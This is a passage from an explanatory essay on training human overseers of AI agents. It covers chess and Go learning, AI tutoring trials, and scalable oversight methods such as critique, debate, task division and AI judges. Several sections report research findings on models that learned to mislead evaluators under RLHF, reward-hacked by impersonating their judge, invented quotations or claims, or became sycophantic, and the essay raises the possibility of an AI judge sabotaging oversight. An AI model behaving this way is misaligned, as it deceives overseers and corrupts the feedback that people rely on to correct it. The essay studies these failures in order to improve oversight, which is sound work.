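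| Grandmaster | Solved before teaching | Solved after teaching |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 16 |

Together they went from 13 of 52 puzzles (25%) to 24 of 52 (46%). All four improved, though one did so by only a single puzzle. The later puzzles may have been easier, and no comparison group practised without seeing AlphaZero's calculations.

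The grandmasters' comments make it more likely that they learned something. In one position, a grandmaster developed a bishop to a natural square. AlphaZero first sent the bishop further along the diagonal, which provoked a pawn move that weakened Black's position, and then brought it back there. After seeing the calculations, the grandmaster explained in their own words why this was better. The grandmaster had solved none of the four puzzles on this concept before, and solved two of four new ones afterwards.

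The grandmaster did not learn another concept, valuing space over material, which conflicts with what chess players learn early on. Given a new puzzle, the grandmaster rejected AlphaZero's move because Black seemed able to stay ahead in material. Schut and colleagues also noticed that grandmasters often mentioned AlphaZero's move in their notes and then chose another. An overseer could similarly notice a warning sign and approve the request anyway, so training has to cover acting on warning signs as well as recognising them.

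### Copied moves or better judgement

Professional Go players have had much longer to learn from superhuman programs. Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty*, analysed 5.8 million moves from professional games between 1950 and 2021. For each move they asked a strong program, KataGo, for its own choice and compared the chances of winning:

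quality = 100% − (win rate after KataGo's move − win rate after the player's move).

If KataGo's move gives a 55% chance of winning and the player's gives 52%, the player's move scores 97%. The average quality of players' moves changed little for 66 years, then rose sharply after AlphaGo beat a world champion in 2016 and other strong programs appeared.

The players could have memorised the programs' moves, so Shin and colleagues looked for improvement where memory wouldn't help. They removed the roughly 40% of moves that matched KataGo's choice and found that the remaining moves had still improved. Players also made better moves just after an opponent left the program's preferred sequence. Moves 21 to 50 improved too, even though by move 21, 99% of games have reached a sequence not found in any earlier recorded game.

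The players also became better at playing new moves. Before the programs, the first new move in a game was on average 0.61 percentage points worse than other moves, after adjusting for the player and the stage of the game. Afterwards, new moves improved by 1.11 points and other moves by 0.60, which almost closed the gap.

This evidence doesn't completely rule out memory as an explanation. A player might remember a program's second choice, or a general pattern that suits many positions. But a pattern that works in unfamiliar positions is the kind of knowledge an overseer needs. The study also had no comparison group of professionals who went without the programs, but the programs are the most likely cause of the improvement because it came after six flat decades.

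Unlike overseers, who often get feedback late, Go players can have a program grade every move within seconds and can replay the game to try an alternative.

### Why the tutoring trials disagree

Chess grandmasters and Go professionals are unusually motivated learners. In several large trials reported in 2026, more ordinary learners used AI tutors, and the results ranged from a substantial gain to a substantial loss.

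Google and Fab AI's *Teaching with Gemini* (2026) describes a trial with 1,763 students in Sierra Leone. Teachers used Gemini in half of their maths lessons for eight weeks. They set the goals and opening questions, had students work in pairs with the AI, and then led a class discussion. In *One Click Away*, Oreopoulos and Low (2026) followed 18 middle schools in Tennessee for two years. Students who were behind in maths practised on the Khan Academy website, where a tutor in a chat window was available to give hints rather than answers.

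Liu, Sweet and colleagues randomly chose which of 30 instructors at the University of Maryland would add an optional AI assistant to their courses (*The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor on Student Performance*). In the largest trial, Li, Bray and colleagues helped instructors build AI activities for their own classes and measured learning with exams taken without AI (*Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities*, 2026).

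| Trial | How students used the AI | Effect, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| Sierra Leone | In lessons that teachers planned around it | +0.26 |
| Tennessee | By choice, during compulsory practice | +0.06 to +0.08 |
| University of Maryland | By choice, during or outside study time | −0.37 in sections of the same course |
| 19 universities | In activities that instructors designed | +0.32 |

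In Tennessee, 96% of students tried the tutor, but the typical student used it in only 17% of the exercise sessions in which they made a mistake. Only 14.5% of students' messages contained a mathematical question or a step of reasoning. The gains were about the same as the website produces without AI, so ordinary practice could explain them.

The Maryland result is harder to interpret. Bartanen (2026), in *AI tutoring lowers student performance and engagement. Or does it?*, points out that only about 15% of students with access ever used the assistant, and that about 40% of those used it once. If the whole loss came from the users, each would have fallen by an average of

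0.37 / 0.15 ≈ 2.5 standard deviations,

which is hardly believable. Something else must have lowered the grades, such as a difference between the two groups of instructors or a change in how they taught. The estimate across all courses was smaller (−0.29) and less certain. The trial is therefore weak evidence that the assistant harmed anyone's learning, but it does show how little students may use a tool that their course doesn't require.

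The two clear gains most plausibly came from teachers making the AI part of work that students had to think about. In Sierra Leone, students asked directly for answers in only 5% of conversations. Most instructors in the 19-university trial required students to attempt a problem and explain their reasoning before getting an answer. At Maryland, by contrast, only two instructors ended the term with the assistant set to guide students instead of answering them. This fits the earlier Turkish experiment, where a chatbot that gave hints avoided the harm that a plain one caused.

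The trials also differ in their comparison groups. Sierra Leone is short of qualified teachers, so ordinary lessons there may have been easier to improve on. In Tennessee, many of the students without the tutor used other maths software. Li and colleagues couldn't tell which of their instructors' many designs worked best. Their trial and the one in Sierra Leone tested AI and teaching together, so an employer who buys only the chatbot shouldn't expect the same result.

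The students in Sierra Leone who started out stronger gained more. The estimated benefit rises by 0.195 for each standard deviation of prior ability, so a student one standard deviation above average would gain about 0.45, while a student one standard deviation below would gain about 0.06. If overseers learn in the same way, AI-based training could help least the newcomers who have no experience of the work they oversee.

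The trials don't establish how long the gains last. Oreopoulos and Low mention a companion experiment in which AI help made students more accurate on the next question but had only a small, uncertain effect on a test a week later. *Making AI Tutoring Productive* (Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues, 2026) found that requiring students to practise until they got three answers in a row right did not by itself improve their results on a delayed test. Adding AI help to that routine looked more promising, though the evidence was borderline. Success during training is therefore a poor guide to what someone will remember. An employer should retest overseers after a month or more, on new cases and without the tutor.

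### How pilots and baggage screeners stay in practice

Pilots need to keep skills they already have. In 2013 the US Federal Aviation Administration advised airlines to encourage flying by hand when conditions allow, after its analysis found an increase in manual handling errors. But the 747 pilots described earlier could still control the plane; they had more trouble keeping track of where they were. Practice should therefore concentrate on the thinking that automation has taken over.

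For an overseer, this means judging some of the agent's work before seeing the assistant's verdict. Once a week, the overseer of the customer records could take 20 of the agent's requests, decide on each from the files alone, and then compare those decisions with the assistant's. At three minutes each, this takes an hour. Filing a few invoices by hand now and then would also help, unlike retyping customer addresses, because it would remind the overseer which folders hold originals.

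Airline crews also return regularly to simulators, where they can rehearse an engine fire safely. A company can build something similar quite cheaply by running its agent on a copy of its files and introducing a fault, or by replaying the log from the night the backups disappeared. The overseer can then practise stopping the agent and restoring the data. But as Bainbridge pointed out in *Ironies of Automation*, nobody can simulate a fault they haven't thought of, so operators need general strategies as well as drilled responses.

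Airport screeners practice on the job with the false images mentioned earlier. Experiments by the psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and his colleagues help explain why they need this practice. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005), people who looked for a tool in cluttered pictures missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, but 30% when only one picture in a hundred did. A later paper, *Low target prevalence is a stubborn source of errors in visual search tasks* (2007), found that short bursts of practice with many targets and full feedback helped people stay alert when targets later became rare.

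This part of a screener's training should transfer well to overseers, because both look for rare dangers among many harmless cases. Suppose an overseer handles 200 requests a day, of which one in 500 is dangerous. Adding four planted requests a day would raise the dangerous share to only about 2%. A better plan might be a ten-minute session each morning with 20 requests, half of them planted, and the right answer shown after each. The company could still plant a few requests during the day to measure how alert the overseer is in real work, as long as the system blocks planted actions even if the overseer approves them.

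Writing the planted errors takes longer than the ten minutes the overseer spends on them. If a knowledgeable colleague needs 15 minutes to write each error, ten new ones a day take two and a half hours. A team would have to share the errors and retire them before people learned to recognise them.

Measuring skill this way also takes patience. To have an 80% chance of detecting a change of size *d* in a catch rate near *p*, an examiner needs roughly

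16 × *p*(1 − *p*) / *d*²

planted errors before the change and as many after it. For a fall from 60% to 50%, that is about 400 each time. At four a day, one overseer would need 100 working days to complete each set. Ten overseers would complete it in ten days, but the result would describe the team's average rather than any one person.

Planted errors mainly keep people willing to report problems. In Wolfe's 2007 experiments, people were less willing to report a target when targets were rare, rather than less able to tell one from the background. After a drill, an overseer who has forgotten that archive_2 holds original invoices could be more suspicious of every deletion but no better at spotting the wrong one. They would also need practice in the underlying work, and an examiner should record false alarms to see whether they have become better at spotting errors or only more willing to report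 them.

### What training can't do

Training alone cannot keep pace with AI, because people have a fixed number of hours. An overseer who spends 1,500 hours a year reviewing actions at two minutes each can review 45,000 of them. If a company's agents take a million actions a year, that is 4.5%. Training that doubled the overseer's speed would raise this to 9%, but it would fall back to 4.5% if the company ran twice as many agents.

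Models also change while people are still learning about them. Google replaced Gemini 2.5 Pro with Gemini 3.0 Pro six weeks into the trial in Sierra Leone. This didn't matter much to students, since the maths stayed the same, but someone studying the model's mistakes would have had to check which ones remained. If a ten-hour course on one model's failures saves an hour a week, it takes ten weeks to make up the time spent on it, which is too long if the model is replaced after six weeks.

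People may also be unable to learn some of the concepts that models use, however much they are taught. Schut and colleagues had selected concepts that another program could learn, and the grandmasters are among the best players in the world. Even so, the grandmasters found AlphaZero's move in fewer than half of the puzzles after the lesson. When people can't learn to judge a model's work directly, they need other help, such as watching two AI systems debate it.

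### Which abilities repay the effort

None of these studies trained people to supervise agents, so the case for teaching one ability before another rests on reasoning about costs and how long the knowledge stays useful.

Knowledge of a tool's typical failures is valuable but goes out of date. Overseers should learn how a particular model fails through short, frequent drills that the company revises after each update. Some warnings last longer, such as that any summary can leave out the important event, or that a second opinion from a similar model may repeat the first model's mistake.

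Choosing what to check probably repays training best. Suppose that 5 of 200 requests are harmful and the overseer has time to examine 20. If they choose at random and recognise 60% of the harmful requests they examine, they will catch

5 × (20/200) × 0.60 = 0.3

on average. Training that raised their recognition rate to 90% would increase this only to 0.45. But if they know which files the company couldn't replace, and so choose 20 requests that include four of the harmful ones, they will catch 2.4 with no improvement in recognition at all. Knowledge of the company's files also survives a change of model.

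Knowing when to stop the agent can help even an overseer who can't tell whether it is wrong. If a pause costs *C*, the possible loss is *L* and the chance that a pause would prevent it is *p*, stopping is worthwhile when

*p* × *L* > *C*.

If an hour's pause costs €500 and losing the invoices would cost €50,000, the overseer should stop the agent whenever the chance of losing them is above 1%. The overseer only has to realise that they don't know what is in the folder, not prove that the deletion is a mistake. This is harder than it sounds because people tend to overestimate their own understanding.

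Stopping too readily is also expensive, since five needless pauses a day would cost €2,500. A drill should therefore include both harmless requests that look alarming and dangerous ones that look routine, and the overseer should practise pressing the stop button.

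## Scalable oversight methods and what they leave to the human judge

Practice prepares overseers only for work they can judge. For tasks that people can't reliably judge unaided, researchers are developing scalable oversight methods, in which AI helps people supervise AI. In the four main designs, an AI criticises the work, two AIs debate it, an AI helps split the job into smaller questions, or an AI judges the work in a person's place.

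To see how the designs differ, suppose the company's agent writes a program that deletes duplicate files, treating two files as duplicates if they have the same name and size. The overseer tests it on two identical files, two files with different names and two files of different sizes, and it gets all three right. But a text invoice for €310 can have the same name as one for €850, and the same size because both amounts have three digits, so the program would delete one of them.

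### Why training needs judges who can tell

If the overseer approves this program, the damage may go beyond a lost invoice, because developers use people's approval to train models. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate a model's answers, a second model learns to predict their ratings, and the developer adjusts the first model to get higher predicted ratings. This rewards work that people think is good, so if the raters can't tell good work from work that looks good, the model can get higher ratings by making its work look better without making it better.

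Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, gave an early demonstration. They had people judge the answers of small models from before and after RLHF. In a reading task, 35 evaluators had three minutes to choose between two answers to a question about a long passage, with the model's argument for one of them in front of them. In a programming task, ten students had ten minutes per program and could run tests of their own. Training raised people's approval by 6 to 14 percentage points but barely made the answers more correct. People also approved more of the wrong answers:

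| Task | Wrong answers approved, before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, with a reward model built for this task | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, with a reward model built from general preferences | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Evaluators typically wrote only two or three simple tests per program, so Wen and colleagues imitated them in training by rewarding programs that passed the two simplest tests for each problem. In one pair of incorrect programs, the one written after training passed every test the evaluators wrote but only 26.8% of the full set. The one written before training passed 58.3%, but its clear layout let evaluators find the error easily.

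The experiment had serious faults, however. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined its code and found that it cut the reading passages so short that 86–88% no longer contained the answer. The reward model received no passages at all. The model being trained therefore had little chance to learn to answer correctly, though it could still learn to sound correct. When Chandna and colleagues repeated one of the reading set-ups with full passages and a newer model, accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training. They didn't repeat the part with human evaluators or retrain the programming model, though they found that the code had also cut short about a third of the programming problems.

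Wen and colleagues' percentages are therefore a poor guide to how much ordinary training misleads people. The experiment still shows what can happen when a reward depends on a judge who lacks the information to recognise the truth, the situation scalable oversight is meant to address.

Chandna and colleagues accept that rewarding approval gives models a reason to mislead, and that this has happened in real products. *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) mentions the best-known case, in which OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o in April 2025 because the model had become too flattering. It also cites research in which human raters tended to prefer answers that matched the user's beliefs. Raters with this preference teach the model to agree with people, whether or not they are right.

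### Critique

In critique, an AI looks for faults in the work, and the person decides whether each fault is real and whether it matters. A critic might tell the overseer that the file program never compares contents, and offer the two invoices as an example. The overseer can check this without understanding every line of the program, by making two such files, running the program and seeing whether one disappears.

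Here the critic extends the overseer's capability, because the overseer tests the claim and can catch a false one. If the critic also warned that the program crashes on empty folders, the overseer could test that too. But if the overseer rejects every program the critic complains about and approves all the rest, the critic has replaced the overseer.

William Saunders and colleagues at OpenAI found in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022) that critiques from a model helped people notice flaws in summaries they would otherwise have missed. Larger models were better critics, but flaws in their own work were harder to criticise. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024), Nat McAleese and colleagues tested an OpenAI model called CriticGPT on program code. It found more bugs than people did. People who used it found about as many bugs as it found alone, but they filtered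 out some of the bugs it had reported in error.

How much a person adds depends on what the AI shows them. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, warns that a rater who is "spoon-fed" an answer with a persuasive explanation might always defer to it. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) tested this at the same company in *Human-AI Complementarity*, asking raters to decide whether sentences from Google's Gemini model were factually accurate. Nine groups saw different selections of material from an AI that searched the web, quoted evidence, reasoned about it and gave a verdict. A tenth group had no help. The most informative results come from 280 sentences on which the AI was unsure of its verdict.

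Unaided raters correctly judged 71.3% of the sentences the AI got right and 61.5% of those it got wrong. Raters who saw the search results and quotations, but not the AI's reasoning or verdict, scored 79.3% and 64.0%, so the evidence helped them when the AI was right and did not lower their accuracy when it was wrong. Raters who also saw the reasoning and verdict scored 86% when the AI was right, but did significantly worse than unaided raters when it was wrong.

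Seeing the two invoices would therefore help an overseer of the file program more than reading a paragraph that ends in "unsafe". But the advantage may not last. In a later round of the experiment, when the raters had more practice, the evidence no longer helped them, and seeing the AI's full reasoning, verdict and confidence made them less accurate than when they worked alone.

### Debate

A critic may miss a fault or invent one, and in a critique no one challenges what the critic says. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed a remedy in *AI safety via debate* (2018). Two equally capable AIs argue for opposite answers, and a person decides who is right. The winner gets the reward, so each AI gains by exposing the other's mistakes. The proposal relies on the idea that it is harder to tell a convincing lie than to refute one.

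In a debate about the file program, one AI might argue that files with the same name and size are duplicates. The other describes the two invoices as a counterexample, which narrows the question from the whole program to two files. The first must then either deny that the program would delete one of them, which the overseer can test, or argue that such files never occur, which someone who knows the company's invoices can reject.

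In debate, the person still judges the disputed point, so the method extends their capability as long as they can settle that point. If they can't, they may pick the debater who writes better, and then they add nothing to the result.

In the first experiment, the judge was an image classifier that saw only six pixels of a handwritten digit. It was right 59.4% of the time with random pixels and 88.9% when two debaters chose them. In later experiments, human judges answered questions about a story they could not read, while the debaters could quote from it. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), Julian Michael and colleagues used skilled human debaters. Judges were right 84% of the time after a debate and 74% after consultancy, in which a single expert argues for one answer, right or wrong. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Akbir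 Khan and colleagues used AI debaters. Human judges were right 88% of the time with debate, and 60% with only the question and the possible answers.

Those judges used the quotations to learn what was in the story, so part of debate's benefit may come from the evidence rather than the argument. In other experiments where judges could see all the material, debate helped much less reliably.

### The October 2026 trial with human judges

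A newer trial, *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), gave the debaters no hidden text. It covered ten scientific and technical subjects that most people know little about, such as supersonic aircraft and mirror-image molecules. For each subject, the researchers wrote ten pairs of statements, each with one true statement and one false. For example, participants had to decide whether the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s or only funded research into them.

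Participants chose a statement and rated their confidence. They then read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, each with three turns of up to 100 words, and chose again. Others questioned a single AI consultant, which argued for either the true or the false statement. Another group read a debate and then answered a question on a *different* point within the same subject, to show whether what they had learned would carry over. Each person saw only one debate or consultant. The published percentages correspond to these numbers of people:

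| | People | Right before | Right after | Wrong to right | Right to wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | 92 | 38 (41.3%) | 53 (57.6%) | 19 | 4 |
| Consultant | 80 | 41 (51.3%) | 39 (48.8%) | 16 | 18 |
| Debate, then a related question | 89 | 45 (50.6%) | 52 (58.4%) | – | – |

The improvement after debate was statistically significant (*p* = 0.028). The debate corrected nearly five times as many people as it misled, while the consultant misled slightly more people than it corrected. Yet confidence rose most with the consultant, from 57% to 73%, compared with 58% to 68% with debate, so a supervisor who relied on the judges' confidence would have preferred the consultant.

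The final score of 57.6% is still low, since guessing would give 50%. If all 92 people had guessed, 53 or more would have been right about 9% of the time. The starting score was below 50% because Carro and colleagues balanced the sample so that about half of the people began with a false general belief, such as that supersonic aircraft don't exist. Among those 45 people, the number who answered correctly rose from 9 to 20, so most were still wrong after the debate.

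The data from Carro and colleagues don't support their claim that the benefit carried over to related questions. The rise from 50.6% to 58.4% compares answers to different questions, and the final score was not significantly better than guessing (*p* = 1.0 after correction for multiple tests). The researchers also note that people scored about the same on the related question as on the one they had seen debated. But the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from 13 points worse on the related question to 15 points better, so a large loss is possible. The trial was too small to show whether the benefit carried over.

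Combining judges' votes helped more than having the judges talk to each other. Carro and colleagues put judges into groups of three after the experiment and combined their votes, weighting each by the judge's confidence. The groups' accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debates to 65.3% after them. In a separate condition, judges discussed the question with each other after the debate, and their accuracy hardly changed (63.0% before the discussion and 62.2% after).

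The study's title overstates the results for AI judges, which were mixed. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.8% to 90.4% after reading the debates. Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, which could be due to chance, and the small model Gemma 3 4B fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. The larger models started well ahead of the human judges, probably because their training data included the facts, so they had less room to improve.

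The researchers also instructed models to start from a false belief. With this instruction, Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 13.1% to 8.1%, while Gemini 2.5 Pro's rose from 3.5% to 20.2%. The researchers told these models both to answer from the assigned viewpoint and to revise it for strong enough reasons, so the models may have kept some wrong answers because they were following instructions, whereas the people were defending their own beliefs.

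### Debate as a source of training rewards

A developer who needs millions of ratings can't ask people to read millions of debates, so researchers have also tested AI judges. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) had a strong model solve programming problems and visual logic puzzles and argue for its answers. A second copy of the model acted as a critic and either agreed or disagreed. A weaker model then judged whether each answer was right, and a developer could use that verdict as a reward.

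Adding the critic raised the judge's score by between 7 and 16 points in three of the five pairs of strong and weak models tested, and made no difference in the other two. The score gives equal weight to performance on right and wrong answers. Most of the benefit came from the judge approving fewer wrong answers. Approving a wrong answer is the worse mistake in training because it rewards bad work.

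The critic helped only when it was better than the judge at recognising wrong answers and the judge checked the critic's claims. In one of the unsuccessful pairs, the judge worked through the problem itself in 67–82% of its correct verdicts without a critic, but in only 16–31% with one. It summarised the critic's opinion instead of testing it. People do the same with advice, and giving the judge something to run or look up may be the remedy in both cases.

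Elasky and colleagues also found that the critic's first statement gave almost all the benefit and that further rounds of argument added no measurable benefit. For a single verdict, a critique may therefore work as well as a debate and take less effort. But the researchers didn't train a model on the verdicts, and a judge that handles ordinary mistakes well may do badly once a model has learned the judge's weaknesses.

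In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind trained a Gemini model to solve maths problems, with a weaker Gemini model as the judge. The judge never saw the correct answers, but the researchers had them and could check whether the model's maths improved as its rewards rose.

Without a critic, the rewards kept rising while accuracy fell. The model learned to sound authoritative, to declare problems flawed, and to insert text that pretended to come from the judge. Less than a third of the way through training, about 90% of its answers contained such impersonation. With a critic that earned more when the judge rejected the answer, accuracy peaked higher and stayed near its peak. It reached 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without the critic and 77.3% when the researchers rewarded correct answers directly. The critic thus closed

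(74.7 − 72.6) / (77.3 − 72.6) ≈ 45%

of the gap. The stability matters more than the two extra points. A developer who has no answer key can't see when accuracy peaks, and so wouldn't know when to stop training.

In this design, an AI judge decides each debate in place of a person. People choose the judge, set the rules and look at samples, but they don't read every debate. If the file program came up in training, the verdict on it would depend on whether the AI judge understood the invoice example.

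### Does debate reward persuasion?

Debate rewards whichever side convinces the judge, so it could train models to be more persuasive instead of more honest. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg et al., June 2026) found that AI already out-persuaded debate champions and was nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations.

Rewarding persuasion alone seems to encourage lying. *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026) describes small models trained with rewards only for changing a listener's belief. In one set of test cases with a stubborn listener, a model invented about one claim per conversation before this training and more than six afterwards.

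Those models, though, spoke to a listener without an opponent. In a debate, each invented claim gives the other side something to attack. The October trial supports this reply. When the model spoke alone, it misled as many people as it corrected, but when a copy of it argued back, it corrected far more than it misled. Khan and colleagues found that making both debaters more persuasive made judges more accurate. In Kenton and colleagues' experiment, the pretended verdicts and other tricks largely disappeared once there was a critic.

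But the opponent is also rewarded for persuading. When Kenton and colleagues set no length limit for their critic, it won almost every debate by being long-winded, and they had to limit it to 150 words. They expect critics to exploit the judge unless developers restrict them. They had asked the critic to confirm correct solutions, but late in training it rarely did, because it got no reward for agreeing. When the researchers weakened the judge, the critic routinely invented quotations from the answer it was attacking. Letting the other side reply made the judge more reliable, although the reply was full of capital letters and accusations.

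Even an honest opponent can fail if the argument is too complicated. Suppose the file program were 10,000 lines long and its defender produced a 300-step argument that it was safe. The opponent might be sure the conclusion was false but unable to find the bad step. Researchers call this an obfuscated argument. Jonah Brown-Cohen, Irving and Georgios Piliouras have designed a form of debate to reduce the risk (*Avoiding obfuscation with prover-estimator debate*, 2025). The human trials so far have used questions too simple to test it.

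An opponent is therefore useful mainly when the argument depends on something the judge can check. A judge who can search the text won't be misled by a made-up quotation. It is much harder to protect a judge who must decide whether a five-year research plan is promising, because neither debater can point to a fact that would settle the question today.

### Division into subtasks

Another approach is to break a question that is too hard to judge into easier ones. Christiano, Buck Shlegeris and Amodei described a version called amplification in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (2018). A person divides a hard question into parts, copies of an AI answer the parts, and the person combines the answers. The developer then trains the AI to give the combined answer directly. The improved AI can help with harder questions, and the cycle repeats. In the first experiments, the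 problems were simple computing tasks and a program took the person's role.

The overseer of the file program might ask whether it finds every file, whether it compares names correctly, whether it compares sizes correctly, and whether files that match on both are certain to be duplicates. An AI could answer the first three questions by reading the code, and the overseer can answer the fourth by thinking of the invoices, without reading any code.

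Here the person chooses the questions and sees how the answers fit together. This is a demanding kind of extension. If the overseer forgets the fourth question, the conclusion will be wrong even though every answer is correct. If the AI both chooses and answers the questions, the person only approves a list.

Something close to this happened in the most comparable recent test with people. Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, collected 35,613 judgements from 416 people on 3,957 questions of the kind an overseer might face, such as whether an agent's plan is dangerous or a model is lying. In one condition, Google's Gemini divided each question into subtasks, filled in the answers it was confident about and left the rest to the person. On one set of questions, Gemini filled in 96% of the subtasks, and in 86.5% of sessions it left none blank.

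Groups of three people, deciding by vote, were right 62.5% of the time alone and 64.5% with the subtasks. The small gain hides a loss. Out of 1,000 questions, Gemini alone would get about 366 wrong, and the groups would respond as follows:

| | Groups right, unaided | Groups right, with subtasks |
|---|---|---|
| 366 questions that Gemini gets wrong | 132 | 80 |
| 634 questions that Gemini gets right | 493 | 566 |

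With the subtasks, the groups agreed with more of Gemini's right answers but corrected 52 fewer of its mistakes, the errors an overseer is there to catch.

Giving raters a list of possible answers did no better. The list showed up to three answers from Anthropic's Claude Sonnet, each with a short reason, in random order and without showing which one Claude preferred. On questions that Claude got wrong, the groups' accuracy fell from 36.7% to 20.6%. When Claude's preferred answer was wrong but another on the list was right, raters seldom picked the right one. On a set of questions about lying, they did so only 11% of the time. Groups recognised 89.7% of the unsafe detailed plans for an agent when unaided, 81.2% with the list of answers and 84.9% with the subtasks.

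Shi and colleagues warn that these comparisons are observational, so something other than the help may explain part of the difference. The AI assistants also couldn't search the web, which probably hurt them on factual questions. But the pattern matches the earlier experiments on machine advice, and it appeared with two models and two kinds of help.

### AI judges in place of people

In the remaining design, a second model judges the file program, approving or rejecting it. The person decides what the judge should look for and which of its verdicts to check. The judge replaces the person on every program they don't check. It may also make the same mistake as the model that wrote the program, treating name and size as enough, because models tend to make similar errors.

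Replacing human judges with an AI can make verdicts more accurate. Jain and colleagues' fact-checking AI was right about 87.7% of 1,918 sentences, while a majority vote among human raters was right about 80.6%. A company that wants the most correct verdicts and must choose between the AI and the raters should choose the AI.

It can do better by using both. Jain and colleagues ran their AI 50 times on each sentence and took the share of runs that agreed as its confidence. They kept the AI's verdict when more than 62% agreed and sent the other 280 sentences to people. On those sentences the AI was right 60.5% of the time and people 71.3%, so people got about 30 more of them right:

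280 × (0.713 − 0.605) ≈ 30.

That lifted overall accuracy from 87.7% to 89.3%. When the people could also see the AI's search results and quotations, it rose to 91.3%.

Both gains are probably slightly overestimated. Jain and colleagues chose the 62% threshold because it was among those that worked best on the same sentences. Some of the raters with evidence had also taken part in earlier rounds, and practice helps, since the combination of AI and *unaided* people reached 90.3% in the last round. Still, this is one of the few trials in which people improved on a machine that was better than they were, and they did so on a part of the work where they had something to add.

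The method depends on the AI being unsure when it is wrong. If the judge is 95% confident that the file program is safe, the program never reaches the overseer. Shi and colleagues found this kind of routing much less useful on their safety questions, though the opportunity was large. Claude Sonnet was right 65.3% of the time, and human groups were right on another 12.7% of questions that it got wrong. Someone who always knew which of the two to believe would therefore have been right

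65.3% + 12.7% = 78.0%

of the time. Shi and colleagues tried 260 combinations of questions, models and confidence measures. Even when they picked the best rule for each combination after seeing the results, the rules came out on average 0.3 points *below* whichever of the person and the AI was better alone.

Jain and colleagues give two reasons to keep people involved even if AI judges become better at almost everything. First, what people want is partly up to them, so an AI has to keep asking. Second, an AI judge might deliberately sabotage the process, and a person can't detect this by asking the same judge. In both cases people need to form their own views, which is a reason to avoid any help that leads them to repeat the AI's answers.

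### What judges take away from the help

Almost all of these trials count correct verdicts. That shows whether a method would have produced better ratings at the time, but not whether the judges understood the work or could judge the next piece without help. Of the four scores described at the start, researchers usually measure the person alone and the person with the tool, sometimes the tool alone, and almost never the person alone after using the tool.

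The related questions in the October trial come closest to a test of understanding, but the results were inconclusive. Jain and colleagues found that the unaided accuracy of a pool of raters rose from 75.1% to 82.7% over several rounds. It is reassuring that the raters evidently hadn't become worse at the task. But many of them had worked both with and without the AI, and the study had no comparison group that practised without it, so the AI may have sped up their learning, slowed it down or had no effect.

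A better trial would randomly assign people to judge 50 programs with critiques, with debates, with subtasks or with no help. A month later, they would all judge new programs unaided and say which files each program would handle wrongly. One program might back up files but skip any whose name and size haven't changed since the day before. A judge who understood the dispute about the invoices should see that this program will fail to save a corrected invoice when €310 becomes €850. Knowing only that the critic is usually right would not help, because the judges would be working without one.

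## Who is accountable when a tool did the judging

Suppose the overseer approves the deletion of archive_2 and the company loses its only copies of last month's invoices. The records show that the overseer clicked "approve", but the assistant had already judged the folder safe to delete, and the overseer added no judgment of their own. Whether the overseer should be held accountable for the loss depends on what they could have done and known.

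### Control and knowledge

Philosophers usually set two conditions for holding someone responsible for an act. The control condition is that the person could have acted differently, and the epistemic condition is that they knew enough about the act or could have found out. These match the causal power and epistemic access that Sterz and colleagues require of an overseer.

An approval prompt can meet the control condition, at least formally, without meeting the epistemic one. If the screen shows only "Safe: duplicate files" and the overseer can't look inside the folder, they can refuse but can't find out whether they should.

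In the story so far, the overseer could open the list of files with one click. An overseer who didn't open it was also ignorant, but could have found out. So letting a tool replace your judgement is not in itself an excuse.

After an accident, though, people can easily exaggerate what someone could have known. Suppose the agent makes 960 requests a day, opening and reading each list takes 30 seconds, and the overseer has two hours for the job. Checking everything would take eight hours, so the overseer can check any given request but only 240 in total. An investigator who looks only at archive_2 will see that one click would have saved the invoices. It would be fairer to ask whether the overseer chose sensibly which 240 to check. If they did, the manager who allowed only two hours bears more of the responsibility.

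Responsibility can also mean different things. The overseer may owe the company an explanation without deserving blame, and the company may owe its customers compensation even if nobody was careless.

### When nobody meets the conditions

Sometimes no one seems to have had enough control or knowledge to be responsible. Matthias (2004) argues in *The responsibility gap* that this happens with machines that learn. Normally, the operator can read in a manual what a machine will do, and responsibility passes from the maker to the operator along with control. People who burn down their house while using a candle properly are responsible for the fire. If the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible, because candles aren't supposed to explode.

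Matthias contrasts the candle with a lift that adapts to the traffic in its building. One day it leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and the executive misses an important meeting. The manufacturer couldn't have predicted this, because the lift has changed its own settings since it left the factory. It learns by trial and error, so some errors are unavoidable. Even someone who knows that 97% of such lifts run close to their best can't predict what this one will do. Matthias concludes that blaming anyone for the delay would be unjust, and calls such cases a responsibility gap.

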